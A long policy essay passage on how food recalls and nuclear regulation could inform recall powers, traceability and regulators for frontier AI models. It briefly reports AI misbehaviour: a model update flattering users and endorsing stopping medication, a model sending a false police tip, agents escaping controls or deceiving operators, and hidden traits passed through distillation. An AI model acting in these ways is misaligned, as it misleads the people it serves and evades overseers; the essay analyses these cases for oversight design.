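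The government also has some discretion over whether to tell the public about an outbreak. In late 2024, E. coli in romaine lettuce sickened nearly 90 people in 15 states and killed one. KFF Health News reported that the FDA traced the outbreak to a single processor and ranch, according to an internal memo, but officials never announced it. The infection damaged the kidneys of a nine-year-old boy in Indiana, whose bacteria genetically matched the outbreak strain.

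### What comes back

Once a recall begins, the company notifies its direct customers, who notify theirs, while press releases warn the public. Shops and restaurants pull the food, and the company must destroy it or make it safe. The company then carries out effectiveness checks, contacting or visiting customers to find out whether they received the notice and acted on it. The FDA also does some checks.

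Few studies measure how well this works, and the best-known figures are old. In 2017 the health department's inspector general examined 30 recalls from 2012 to 2015 and found that companies took an average of 57 days, and a median of 29, to start a recall after the FDA learned of the hazard. The inspector general didn't choose the cases at random, so they may have been worse than usual. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that companies recovered only about 36 percent of the food in FDA recalls in 2003. People had probably eaten much of the rest before the recall or thrown it away afterwards, so the figure doesn't show how many ate food they had been warned about.

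The recall of ByHeart infant formula in November 2025 began much faster. The FDA learned of a cluster of babies with botulism on November 6, recommended a recall the next day and warned the public the day after that. By November 11 the recall covered every can the company had made. All 51 babies in the outbreak went to hospital, and none had died as of the FDA's account.

Shops kept selling the formula after the recall. Inspectors made more than 4,000 store checks and found it in over 175 places across 36 states, in one case more than three weeks after the recall, according to the FDA. CBS News' *FDA warns 4 major retailers about failure to quickly stop sales* reports that the agency sent warning letters to Walmart, Target, Kroger and Albertsons. Target had it on shelves in 20 states and offered some at a discount, according to Food Safety News (2025). This should have been an easy recall,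 because it covered every lot of one well-publicized brand, so nobody had to check the code on a can.

The European Union also has a Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed. A member that learns of a serious risk tells the European Commission, which warns the other members. Food Safety Magazine's *Compliance with EU Food Regulations* (2017) explains that an "alert" means dangerous food is on the market and other countries may need to act quickly, while less urgent notices cover cases such as shipments stopped at the border. The article describes a rice company that was still investigating metal fragments in its product when a customer reported them. The report led to a Europe-wide alert, and the company, which had no written recall plan, soon faced questions from its other customers. The authorities dropped the alert three weeks later, after the company persuaded them that the fragments were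 harmless.

### Rolling back a hosted model

Apparently nobody has proposed food recalls as a template for AI in any detail. The closest work borrows mainly from cybersecurity. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, describes what a developer can do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. The developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove particular abilities or shut the model down. O'Brien, Ee and Williams confine their advice to models whose developers still control access, because they consider such restrictions largely unenforceable for open-weight models.

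OpenAI showed in April 2025 how fast a developer with that control can act. On Friday, April 25, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users found that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and some posted examples of it praising decisions to stop taking medication. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the hidden instructions that the model received with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day and required no action from ChatGPT's users, who then numbered around 500 million a week.

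An AI developer can restore the previous version of a model, an option a lettuce company doesn't have. But this also restores the previous version's flaws, so a developer that rolls back a model to remove one danger should check whether the discarded update had fixed another. A rollback also can't undo what happened while the faulty version was in use. Someone who stopped taking medication on the model's advice on Saturday would not have known on Tuesday that the advice came from a faulty version unless OpenAI told them.

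OpenAI was also lucky that the flaw was so easy to see. Its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, which it later called a mistake. With a less obvious flaw, being able to switch a model off within a day may not help much, because nobody knows to do it. Anthropic took about two months to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the police.

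### When users want the product back

OpenAI had more trouble retiring GPT-4o than correcting it. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the model and others because they thought of it as a friend or partner. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, and thousands signed petitions against this. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which could have been several hundred thousand people, since more than 800 million used ChatGPT each week.

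The retirement was a business decision rather than a safety recall, but a recall could meet opposition from some of the people it is meant to protect. By then, families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives to kill themselves. The users who most wanted to keep the model may have included some of those most at risk from it, whereas consumers rarely campaign to keep contaminated food.

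Infant formula is a closer comparison to a widely used AI model, because babies who depend on it can't go without. When Abbott recalled formula and closed a large Michigan plant in February 2022, the loss of supply worsened a national shortage, and some parents struggled to feed their babies. The FDA had to help find other supplies while it dealt with the contamination. A government that switched off a widely used model could likewise interrupt medical record-keeping, customer service and security monitoring at thousands of organizations that had done nothing wrong.

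Developers could reduce that harm by keeping a recent, tested version ready to replace a faulty one, and by practicing the switch. They could also try a narrower measure first, such as removing internet access from a model that is dangerous only when it has that access, so people can still use it for tasks like editing letters. For people who have become emotionally attached to a model, some notice and a way to save their conversations would help, if the danger allows time for either.

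### Models inside other companies' products

Many people use a model without knowing who developed it. A developer may supply its model through a cloud platform to a software company, which sells dentists an appointment-booking tool built on it. If the model starts revealing patients' details, the developer knows the cloud platform but may never have heard of the dentists. Similarly, the peanut processor behind the 2008–09 outbreak could not have listed every cookie that contained its paste.

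The warning therefore has to pass through several companies. If there are four steps between the developer and the people affected, and the notice is passed on promptly 90 percent of the time at each step, about 66 percent of notices arrive on time (0.9 to the power of 4). A public list of withdrawn versions would help, because the dentist or her software company could check it directly. To use the list, she would have to know which model was in the tool, so the software company would need to tell her, and tell her again whenever it changed models.

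The purpose of the notice depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's servers or on a cloud platform that cooperates, the developer can have it switched off and sends the notice to warn customers that their products may stop working. Replacing the model without notice could also cause harm. A company may have tested its tool thoroughly with the old version, and the safer replacement might misread dates or refuse ordinary medical questions. If a customer runs a licensed copy on its own machines, the developer can recall the model only by notifying the customer and depends on the customer to act, as ByHeart depended on the shops.

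### Copies that nobody can call back

In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model. Within about a week, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests, but people had already copied the files and passed them on. Developers who intentionally publish their weights lose control of them from the first day.

If the developer of an open-weight model discovers a dangerous flaw, it can remove the model from its own website and ask hosting platforms such as Hugging Face to do the same. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model. These steps slow its spread and prevent some new downloads. A corrected version, like Elm's in the invented case of the leaking shopping assistants, reaches only the people who choose to install it.

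Food companies can't retrieve all their products either, but uneaten lettuce rots, while a model file doesn't deteriorate. A model can become less useful as better ones appear, and some attacks stop working once their targets improve their defenses, but a model that gives accurate instructions for making a weapon will still do so years later.

For such models, most of the protection that a recall would provide has to come before release. A developer could first offer a new model only on its own servers, watch for dangerous uses for several months, and publish the weights if nothing serious emerged. It could still withdraw the model during the trial. The delay would deprive researchers and small companies of some of the benefits of open models, such as privacy and independence from a large provider. Monitoring would also miss abilities that appear only after someone modifies the weights, so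 testers would need to try such modifications during the trial.

### The power to order a withdrawal

Governments have begun to write recall powers for AI, but these have barely been tested.

| Law or bill | What it allows | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Enforceable since August 2, 2026; no publicly known use |
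| Draft SAFE AI Act | The US government could issue emergency orders to halt AI activity | Draft released December 2; not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model after a verifier reports an imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees; not passed |

A developer that ignores the EU's "request" faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to report a serious incident. Before making a request, the AI Office may open talks in which the developer can offer to fix the problem, somewhat like the FDA's offer of a voluntary recall. The Act defines the recall of an AI *system* as having it returned, taking it out of service or disabling it, but doesn't explain what recalling an open-weight *model* would involve. The Commission could reasonably require a developer to stop distributing such a model and warn known users, but it would be pointless to fine the developer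 for failing to collect every copy.

Italy has set two partial precedents for recalling an AI product, both under data protection law. In March 2023 the Italian privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks until it had made changes. In January 2025 the regulator took similar action against the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models and run them on their own computers.

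The United States may already have gone further without a dedicated law when it reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5. Officials who improvise such a power in an emergency can act quickly if the company cooperates, but neither the company nor the public can know in advance what justifies using it or how to challenge it.

The FDA's procedure would be a reasonable starting point for Congress. It sets how dangerous a product must be, gives the company a chance to act first, and provides a quick hearing. An AI company might have only hours to act, since an agent breaking into other companies' systems could do a great deal of damage in the two weeks that Raw Farm took to change its mind. The law should also let the government restrict one ability of a model, so that it doesn't have to choose between shutting the model down and doing nothing.

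### Version labels as lot codes

A lot code narrows a recall because one day's lettuce may be contaminated while the next day's is clean. Exact copies of a model version all have the same parameters, so a fault in one copy is in every copy. This makes testing easier, because investigators can use any copy, while FDA inspectors looking for Cyclospora may test a hundred bags and miss the contaminated one.

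But the parameters are only part of what a user receives. On the Sunday night before the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI changed the model's behavior by changing only its instructions. The public version labels suggested earlier for flaw records would therefore have to change whenever the model, instructions, filters or tools change. Anyone can identify an exact copy of a downloaded model by computing a hash, or short fingerprint, of its file, but altering a single parameter produces a completely different hash.

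The harder job is connecting a harmful event to the model behind it. A laboratory can sequence the genome of bacteria taken from a patient, but an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers may leave only a network address and some commands that many models, or a person, could have typed. Some developers have their agents attach a cryptographic signature to the requests they send to websites, as OpenAI began doing with ChatGPT's agent in 2025, so that a website can confirm the visitor is that agent. Signatures don't help much with an agent that has escaped its controls, which may reach the internet through a route that doesn't add one, or with an open-weight agent whose owner wants to stay anonymous.

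Developers' records are more promising. Suppose the hospital finds that someone entered its network between 3:12 and 3:40 a.m. on May 4. A government agency could send the times and addresses to every frontier developer and require each to search its agents' activity within 24 hours, the same deadline as in the food traceability rule. If one finds a match, the agency learns which model acted, for which customer and under what instructions. If none does, it becomes more likely that the intruder was an open-weight model, a model from a developer the agency didn't ask, or a human, though a company with poor records would also find nothing. The request should be narrow, because the records also contain customers' private work.

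After a match, investigators still have to work out who should fix the problem. One company may have trained the model, another may have built the agent, and a third may have given it the hospital's password by mistake. If the fault lies in the model, its developer may need to warn or cut off every customer. If it lies in one company's setup, withdrawing the model would harm thousands of others for no benefit. Food investigators similarly have to decide whether a farm, a processor or a restaurant's dirty chopping board contaminated a salad.

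### Models made from a faulty model

People often adapt an open-weight model by training it further on their own data, then publish the result, which others adapt again. Alibaba said in early 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models from its Qwen family. People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the model it came from, and the site displays these links as a family tree. This is much like recording one step back in a food supply chain, but it is voluntary and nobody has to answer a regulator within 24 hours.

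Even a complete family tree would show only which models to check, not which ones have the flaw. Salmonella in peanut paste stays dangerous in a cookie unless heat kills it. The Food Traceability Rule makes an exception for food treated this way if the company keeps proof of the treatment. Further training is less dependable, because it may remove a model's flaw, leave it unchanged or hide it from the usual tests.

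Flaws can also pass to a model that shares none of the faulty model's published files. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, can transfer traits that are not visible in those outputs. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favor owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on the numbers alone. The second model named owls as its favorite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect generally appeared only when both models came from the same original model.

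A recall notice for a faulty model should therefore reach people who trained other models on its outputs and people who adapted its weights. Each of them would need to run the test that exposed the flaw, because a model derived from the faulty one may not have inherited it. The developer could publish the test with the notice when doing so is safe. If the test consists of requests for weapons instructions, a trusted laboratory would have to run it for them.

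## What kind of body should hold these powers

Most of the current bills in Congress would put the Commerce Department in charge of testing models for weapons instructions, conducting inspections and audits, and ordering models withdrawn. The department also helps American companies sell AI abroad. The United States once let a single agency both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Britain let a single ministry do the same for food. Both governments eventually separated the two jobs.

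### Four kinds of institution

| | CERT/CC | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | FDA, for food | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can compel | Nothing | Nobody can build or run a reactor without its license; it can fine and shut plants | Most foods need no approval; it can inspect, order recalls and suspend a factory's registration | Inspections that a country has agreed to |
| Who pays | The US government | Mostly the companies it licenses | Mostly taxpayers | Member countries |
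| Who controls its leaders | A university | The president appoints five commissioners to fixed terms, with Senate approval | The president can dismiss its head at any time | Member countries |
| How fast it acts | Days | Hours in an emergency, years for a new license | Days for a warning, years for a new rule | Hours or days for some inspections, years for a dispute |

CERT/CC, which coordinates software vulnerability reports, gets results mainly by publishing. Its standard policy is to disclose a vulnerability 45 days after first contacting the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. Because it can't punish anyone, companies have little to lose by talking to it. An AI body on this model could start work within weeks, but it couldn't compel developers to respond. It would also need more than one source of funding, or it could face a funding scare like the CVE program's in 2025.

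Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company. A company must convince the NRC that a reactor is safe before running it. A food company can usually sell a new soup without asking anyone, and the FDA has to find a reason to stop it. The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff, because a licensing agency that falls behind delays good products, while a product-safety agency misses bad ones.

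The NRC's fees create less of a conflict of interest than they may seem to. Operators pay roughly $5 million a year for each power reactor, but Congress sets the agency's budget and operators can't switch to a more lenient regulator. The peanut processor that paid for its own audit could have switched to a more lenient auditor.

### Two regulators that also promoted their industries

In 1954 Congress let private companies build nuclear reactors, and gave the US Atomic Energy Commission the job of both encouraging them and making sure their plants were safe. A decade later, experts working for the commission concluded that the worst possible accident could kill about 45,000 people, far more than an earlier study had estimated. The commission kept these findings from the public until 1973. By then, some scientists from its own laboratories had testified that the commission was too confident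 about reactors' emergency cooling systems.

Britain's agriculture ministry was likewise responsible for both the interests of farmers and the safety of what they produced. After vets identified mad cow disease in 1986, the ministry repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 its minister offered his young daughter a hamburger in front of reporters. In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had a new brain disease, probably from exposure to infected cattle. More than 170 people in Britain have since died of it.

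The United States and Britain both moved safety work to new agencies. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, giving its safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Safety was one motive, but the oil crisis had also made politicians want faster energy research and licensing. Britain opened the Food Standards Agency in 2000. It has no minister in charge, answers to Parliament through health ministers, and can publish the advice it gives the government.

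The British case shows that combining the two jobs can do damage even when officials are honest. A public inquiry concluded that the ministry had no policy of favoring farmers over consumers and that the government had not lied. Officials mostly believed the risk was remote, and were so anxious to prevent panic that they reassured people too much. When the link to human disease emerged, the public felt betrayed. A safety verdict is much less useful if people think the body that issued it wanted a particular answer.

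Neither reform fully solved the problem. The commission that investigated Three Mile Island found in 1979 that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had inherited many of its staff from its predecessor. In late 2001 the NRC's experts wanted to shut the Davis-Besse plant early for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February 2002, when workers found the corroded reactor lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency, which had no duty to promote the industry, had allowed the delay in large part because it wanted to limit the owner's financial losses.

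### Safety work inside a commerce department

The Commerce Department has a fairly direct conflict of interest. Since 2025 it has run a program to promote exports of American AI. The department's AI testing center, at NIST, also represents American interests abroad. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal bill drafted in June, would keep both roles. The Cato Institute explains that the center would receive reports about catastrophic risks and also represent the United States in negotiations on international standards. An official who had just persuaded another country to buy an American model would find it awkward to announce that the model was unsafe.

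There are still reasons to put the regulator there. The department already employs people who test frontier models, and a new agency would take years to hire its own. The department also enforces export controls, so promoting trade isn't its only job. The European Union has accepted a similar mix of roles in its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act and supports AI innovation.

The Agriculture Department offers a compromise. It still both inspects American meat and oversees programs that advertise beef, but in 1994 Congress created a separate under secretary for food safety so that the inspectors no longer reported to the official in charge of marketing. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar with an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. But in the version described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would choose this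 official, and the Secretary, not the Under Secretary, would decide whether to suspend a model.

If Congress keeps the regulator in the department, it could at least require Senate confirmation and a fixed term. It could also copy the British right to publish advice. The Secretary could still overrule an under secretary who recommended blocking a model, but the public would learn of the disagreement, with any dangerous details removed.

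The body's budget and permanence also matter. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the June draft would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, fees from developers and verifiers, and special authority over pay. By comparison, the NRC spends more than $900 million a year. The center currently exists by decision of a Commerce Secretary, and the draft would put it into law, but only for three years. That deadline would force Congress to update the law, but it would also make the jobs less attractive and give a company in a dispute with the regulator a reason to wait for the law to expire.

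### The proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were competing, as Hashim and colleagues describe. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on what a developer must do before release.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The model must meet safety standards set by the government | The developer needs the government's approval | No license and no binding federal safety standards |
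| Who checks | Government evaluators | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House | A Democratic senator | A House Democrat; its original Republican co-sponsor has not formally joined |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced MONITOR on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill is the closest to nuclear licensing. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

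Besides embedding evaluators, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let NIST's AI testing center require a specified level of human oversight of AI development, which could amount to a ban on AI research that no human directs. Its sponsors promise civil penalties, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law.

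FRONTIER is the least demanding, but its July version included procedural safeguards. A provisional order to suspend a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the government could renew a final order only with new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The bill also barred the use of any other federal power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

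That last clause would matter because the Commerce Department has already improvised, using export controls to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable model. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) doesn't say whether the decision was wise, but it objects that the legal basis was questionable and that the company got no due process. Writing the power into law would fix those problems, but it could also weaken the power. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic gave to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. A good statute therefore has to let officials act at least as quickly as they can by improvising.

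Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have been negotiating a separate bill. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block some releases (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government would have, and the main dispute was over who would run the tests.

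Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is not part of those talks, but she published six principles in October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says that NIST should write enforceable standards and that covered models should have to pass an independent audit against them before release. An aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) suggested that tests for nuclear or biological weapons might need national security experts, while outside testers might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators. The principles leave open who would enforce the standards. NIST has little experience with enforcement because most of its standards are voluntary, and companies may become more guarded with its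 scientists if a failed test can lead to a fine.

Other lawmakers have chosen other departments. In August 2026 Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, proposed the ATOMIC Act with her Democratic colleague Sara Jacobs. Under the act, Department of Energy laboratories would test advanced models for nuclear risks before public release, according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). The tests would include checking whether a model helps someone make a weapon, reveals restricted data or schemes in connection with nuclear facilities. One of Maloy's aides described the testing as research and said, "That's not putting guardrails on it." Three months later, Maloy was backing a bill that would let the government block releases.

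The laboratories are a sensible place to test whether a model can explain how to build a bomb, because their staff can recognize a correct answer and have clearance to read it. They are a less obvious place to judge whether an agent can escape its controls. A 2025 Senate bill would have given the Department of Energy a wider role. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes compulsory testing there for any developer above a computing threshold. The department is also not neutral, since it works with AI companies to speed up scientific research.

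Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). None of these proposals would create the independent commission that Cass Sunstein called for. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, under Democratic control, will have to be reintroduced.

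### The case against licensing

The main objection to a nuclear-style regulator is that it may have stifled the industry it oversaw. According to the critics' figures in a 2025 presidential order on the NRC, the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete. Only two of the reactors authorized since then have entered commercial operation. If nuclear plants would have replaced coal, excessive caution caused deaths. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. An AI regulator that delayed a model useful to doctors could also do harm that nobody would trace to the regulator.

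Regulation did make reactors more expensive. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required changes to plants that were already under construction, and companies sometimes had to tear out finished work. Interest rates were high, so each year of delay added to the cost.

But utilities stopped ordering reactors before the accident, and later canceled every one they had ordered after 1974. Electricity demand had grown much more slowly since the oil crisis, so they needed fewer plants of any kind. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues found that "soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. It attributed the growing cost of containment buildings only partly to safety rules.

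The two recent reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, got their license in 2012, about four years after the application. They took more than a decade longer to finish and cost about $35 billion, over twice the original estimate. The builders had started with incomplete designs and inexperienced suppliers, and the reactors' designer went bankrupt during construction. Another company abandoned two similar reactors in South Carolina in 2017, although it had a license.

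South Korea reduced the cost of building reactors under a licensing system by building the same designs repeatedly. The example is imperfect, because investigators found in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts. Licensing alone evidently does not make reactors unaffordable, but it can when combined with changing rules and one-of-a-kind designs, both of which are common in AI.

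Speed would matter much more for AI than for nuclear power. A four-year review is tolerable for a reactor that will run for sixty years, but it would effectively ban a model. Suppose six developers each release four major models a year and a review takes 60 days. The regulator would handle 24 reviews a year, with about four in progress at any time. A small expert staff could manage that, though each release would be delayed by two months. If developers also needed approval every time they changed a model's instructions or filters, which might be weekly, there would be another 312 reviews a year.

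The workload therefore depends on which changes need approval. The FRONTIER Act would give the regulator 180 days to define a "substantial" modification of a model. A license might reasonably cover a range of settings, so that a developer could adjust filters freely within that range but would need approval to give a model internet access for the first time. The license should never delay an urgent fix.

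Licensing can also protect large companies, because they can most easily afford lawyers and tests. Most bills try to avoid this with thresholds. The ATOMIC Act would apply to developers that had invested $2 billion in AI over five years or trained a model with an enormous amount of computing power. But a company that copies a dangerous ability by learning from another model's answers may never reach a threshold based on what the original developer spent. When asked about smaller companies, Maloy's aide pointed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which he said had learned from the answers of American models.

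### How independent the NRC still is

Politicians who accepted the cost objection have already changed the NRC. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which reduced some fees and required a new mission statement saying that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits, and weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power. The order also set a November 2026 target for rewriting the agency's rules, and several of the revised rules were still pending in September.

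The NRC's reviews have become faster. In December 2025 its staff finished their safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the planned 27. This suggests a licensing agency can work much faster without giving up licensing. It will take years of operation to show whether the faster reviews are as thorough.

The president has also gained more control over the agency. A February 2025 order required independent commissions to submit important rules to the White House for review. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep members of two other independent bodies out of office while they challenged their dismissals. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair. The law allows dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said the president had given no such cause.

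Supporters of these changes argue that voters can hold a president responsible for a regulator's decisions but can't vote out a commissioner. This is a serious argument, particularly for decisions about how much risk a country should accept, but it is weaker for technical findings, such as whether a lid is corroded or whether a model helped testers make a toxin. Instructing a regulator to consider the benefits of nuclear power also brings back part of the conflict that Congress tried to end in 1974.

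For AI, this means a commission with fixed terms would be less protected from politics than its designers might hope. Some safeguards don't depend on who can fire the commissioners. A law could require the regulator to publish its test results and explain in writing any decision that overruled its staff. It could also let courts and state officials enforce the rules if the regulator will not. The July version of FRONTIER did some of this by letting state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue for penalties.

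### An atomic agency for AI

AI crosses borders more easily than reactors do, so some people want an international regulator. Vermeer notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In a 2023 essay, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that such an agency might inspect the most advanced projects, require audits, test whether the projects met safety standards, and restrict how they used their systems. A stricter version is a treaty that would forbid anyone to build AI more capable than humans until it can be done safely.

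The agency Altman described would be more powerful than the IAEA, which was founded in 1957 and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare a country's records with what they find, put seals and cameras on stored material, and take samples. They look for quantities that matter for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Countries that accept stronger rules must let inspectors visit some sites with a day's notice or less.

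The IAEA mostly advises on the safety of nuclear power plants. It publishes standards that countries can adopt, and sends review teams when a government invites them. It can't license a reactor or order one to close. After Russia occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, the agency stationed experts there in September 2022. They could report on the damage but could not make either army stop fighting.

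The agency's power over weapons is limited too. If a country breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report the breach to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto action. In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors examine two suspected nuclear waste sites. The agency reported the refusal, but North Korea left the main nuclear treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons program before 1991 while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites.

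Vermeer considers the wider effort against the spread of nuclear weapons a partial success. Only ten countries have ever built or acquired them, although President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Inspections helped, along with American security guarantees and export controls. Inspections let a country show its neighbors that it was not building a bomb, which is useful even if the inspectors have no power to punish.

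An AI agency would have a harder job, because it would need to inspect developers in the United States and China from the start. The nuclear treaty requires full inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France decide which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency that made similar exceptions for the United States and China would miss nearly all the frontier developers.

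It would also need something to count, and computer chips are the most likely candidate, because training a frontier model takes a great many of them and data centers are hard to hide. But chips are easier to move than a reactor, and even a single government has trouble tracking them. Hashim and colleagues report that in the first week of December, members of Congress questioned the head of the chipmaker Nvidia about processors allegedly diverted to China through another company. And once someone has trained a model, counting chips doesn't show where its weights have gone.

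A more modest agency could still be useful. It could confirm that a declared data center had stayed within an agreed limit, pass urgent warnings between governments, and send experts after an accident if the country agreed. These are roughly the things the IAEA does well. The IAEA also promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology, and an AI agency should probably not take on the equivalent role. By Vermeer's account, the program that led to the IAEA's creation probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, even though it also produced many of the tools for limiting that spread.

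### When several regulators share the work

Because Congress added food regulators one at a time, the United States has at least 15 federal agencies administering at least 30 food laws, according to the Government Accountability Office. The division of responsibility is especially complicated for eggs. The FDA is mainly responsible for the safety of eggs in their shells, while the Agriculture Department grades them for quality and inspects factories that make liquid egg.

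In 2010 two Iowa companies recalled about half a billion eggs after a salmonella outbreak. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Agriculture Department graders working at one of them had noticed dirty conditions but had not alerted the FDA. Their job was to check egg quality. Several presidents have proposed combining the food agencies, but Congress has never agreed. Companies and congressional committees are used to their own regulators, and some industries have chosen theirs. American catfish farmers, facing competition from Vietnam, persuaded Congress to move catfish inspection from the FDA to the Agriculture Department.

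The division of AI duties is newer but already complicated.

| Body | Present role in frontier AI | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Require safety frameworks and incident reports | Yes, though New York's and Illinois's laws start in January 2027 |
| NIST's AI testing center | Tests models and writes guidance | No |
| NSA | Decides which models cross a classified threshold for hacking ability | No; the government's reviews are voluntary |
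| White House Super Intelligence Force | Sets deadlines under the September accord and is designing a reporting process | No clear legal power |
| Commerce Department's export controls | Restricted Claude Fable | Yes, under laws meant for other purposes |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act | Yes, with fines and the power to request a recall |

The three state laws are at least similar. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June federal draft closely followed the state laws, although its definition of a critical safety incident was broader in some ways and narrower in others. Because of small differences like that, a company must still decide separately for each regulator whether it has to report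 an event.

The companies prefer a single federal law that replaces the state ones. Nuclear power works this way, since only the NRC can regulate a plant's radiation safety, though states can refuse a plant for economic reasons. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Democrats and some conservatives objected. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes the Texas Republican Chip Roy calling the idea a "non-starter". Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate for a strong federal minimum that states could exceed, and by December all three main bills had taken that approach.

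Food safety offers some support for letting states set stricter rules than the federal government. Before the Jack in the Box outbreak, Washington State required hamburgers to be cooked to a higher minimum temperature than the FDA recommended, and the state was right. If federal law had forbidden stricter rules, the country would have had to wait for the FDA to notice its mistake. A state could also make a bad rule, but a company can often follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, whereas it can't do much about a weak national rule that nobody is allowed to improve.

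The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers sequencing the real hazard in OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, because the proposal relies on tests and auditors that would take years to develop. If Congress canceled the states' reporting rules at once and opened a federal office two years later, nobody would be in charge in the meantime. Congress could instead let each state rule lapse only when an equivalent federal one was working.

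Even with several regulators, a developer could report to just one of them. An American version of the Cyber Resilience Act's shared platform could send the same report to California, NIST's testing center and, if the developer agreed, the EU. The law would also have to name the agency that must act on the report. In Iowa, the FDA had the power to inspect the farm, but nobody had made it the graders' job to tell the FDA what they knew.
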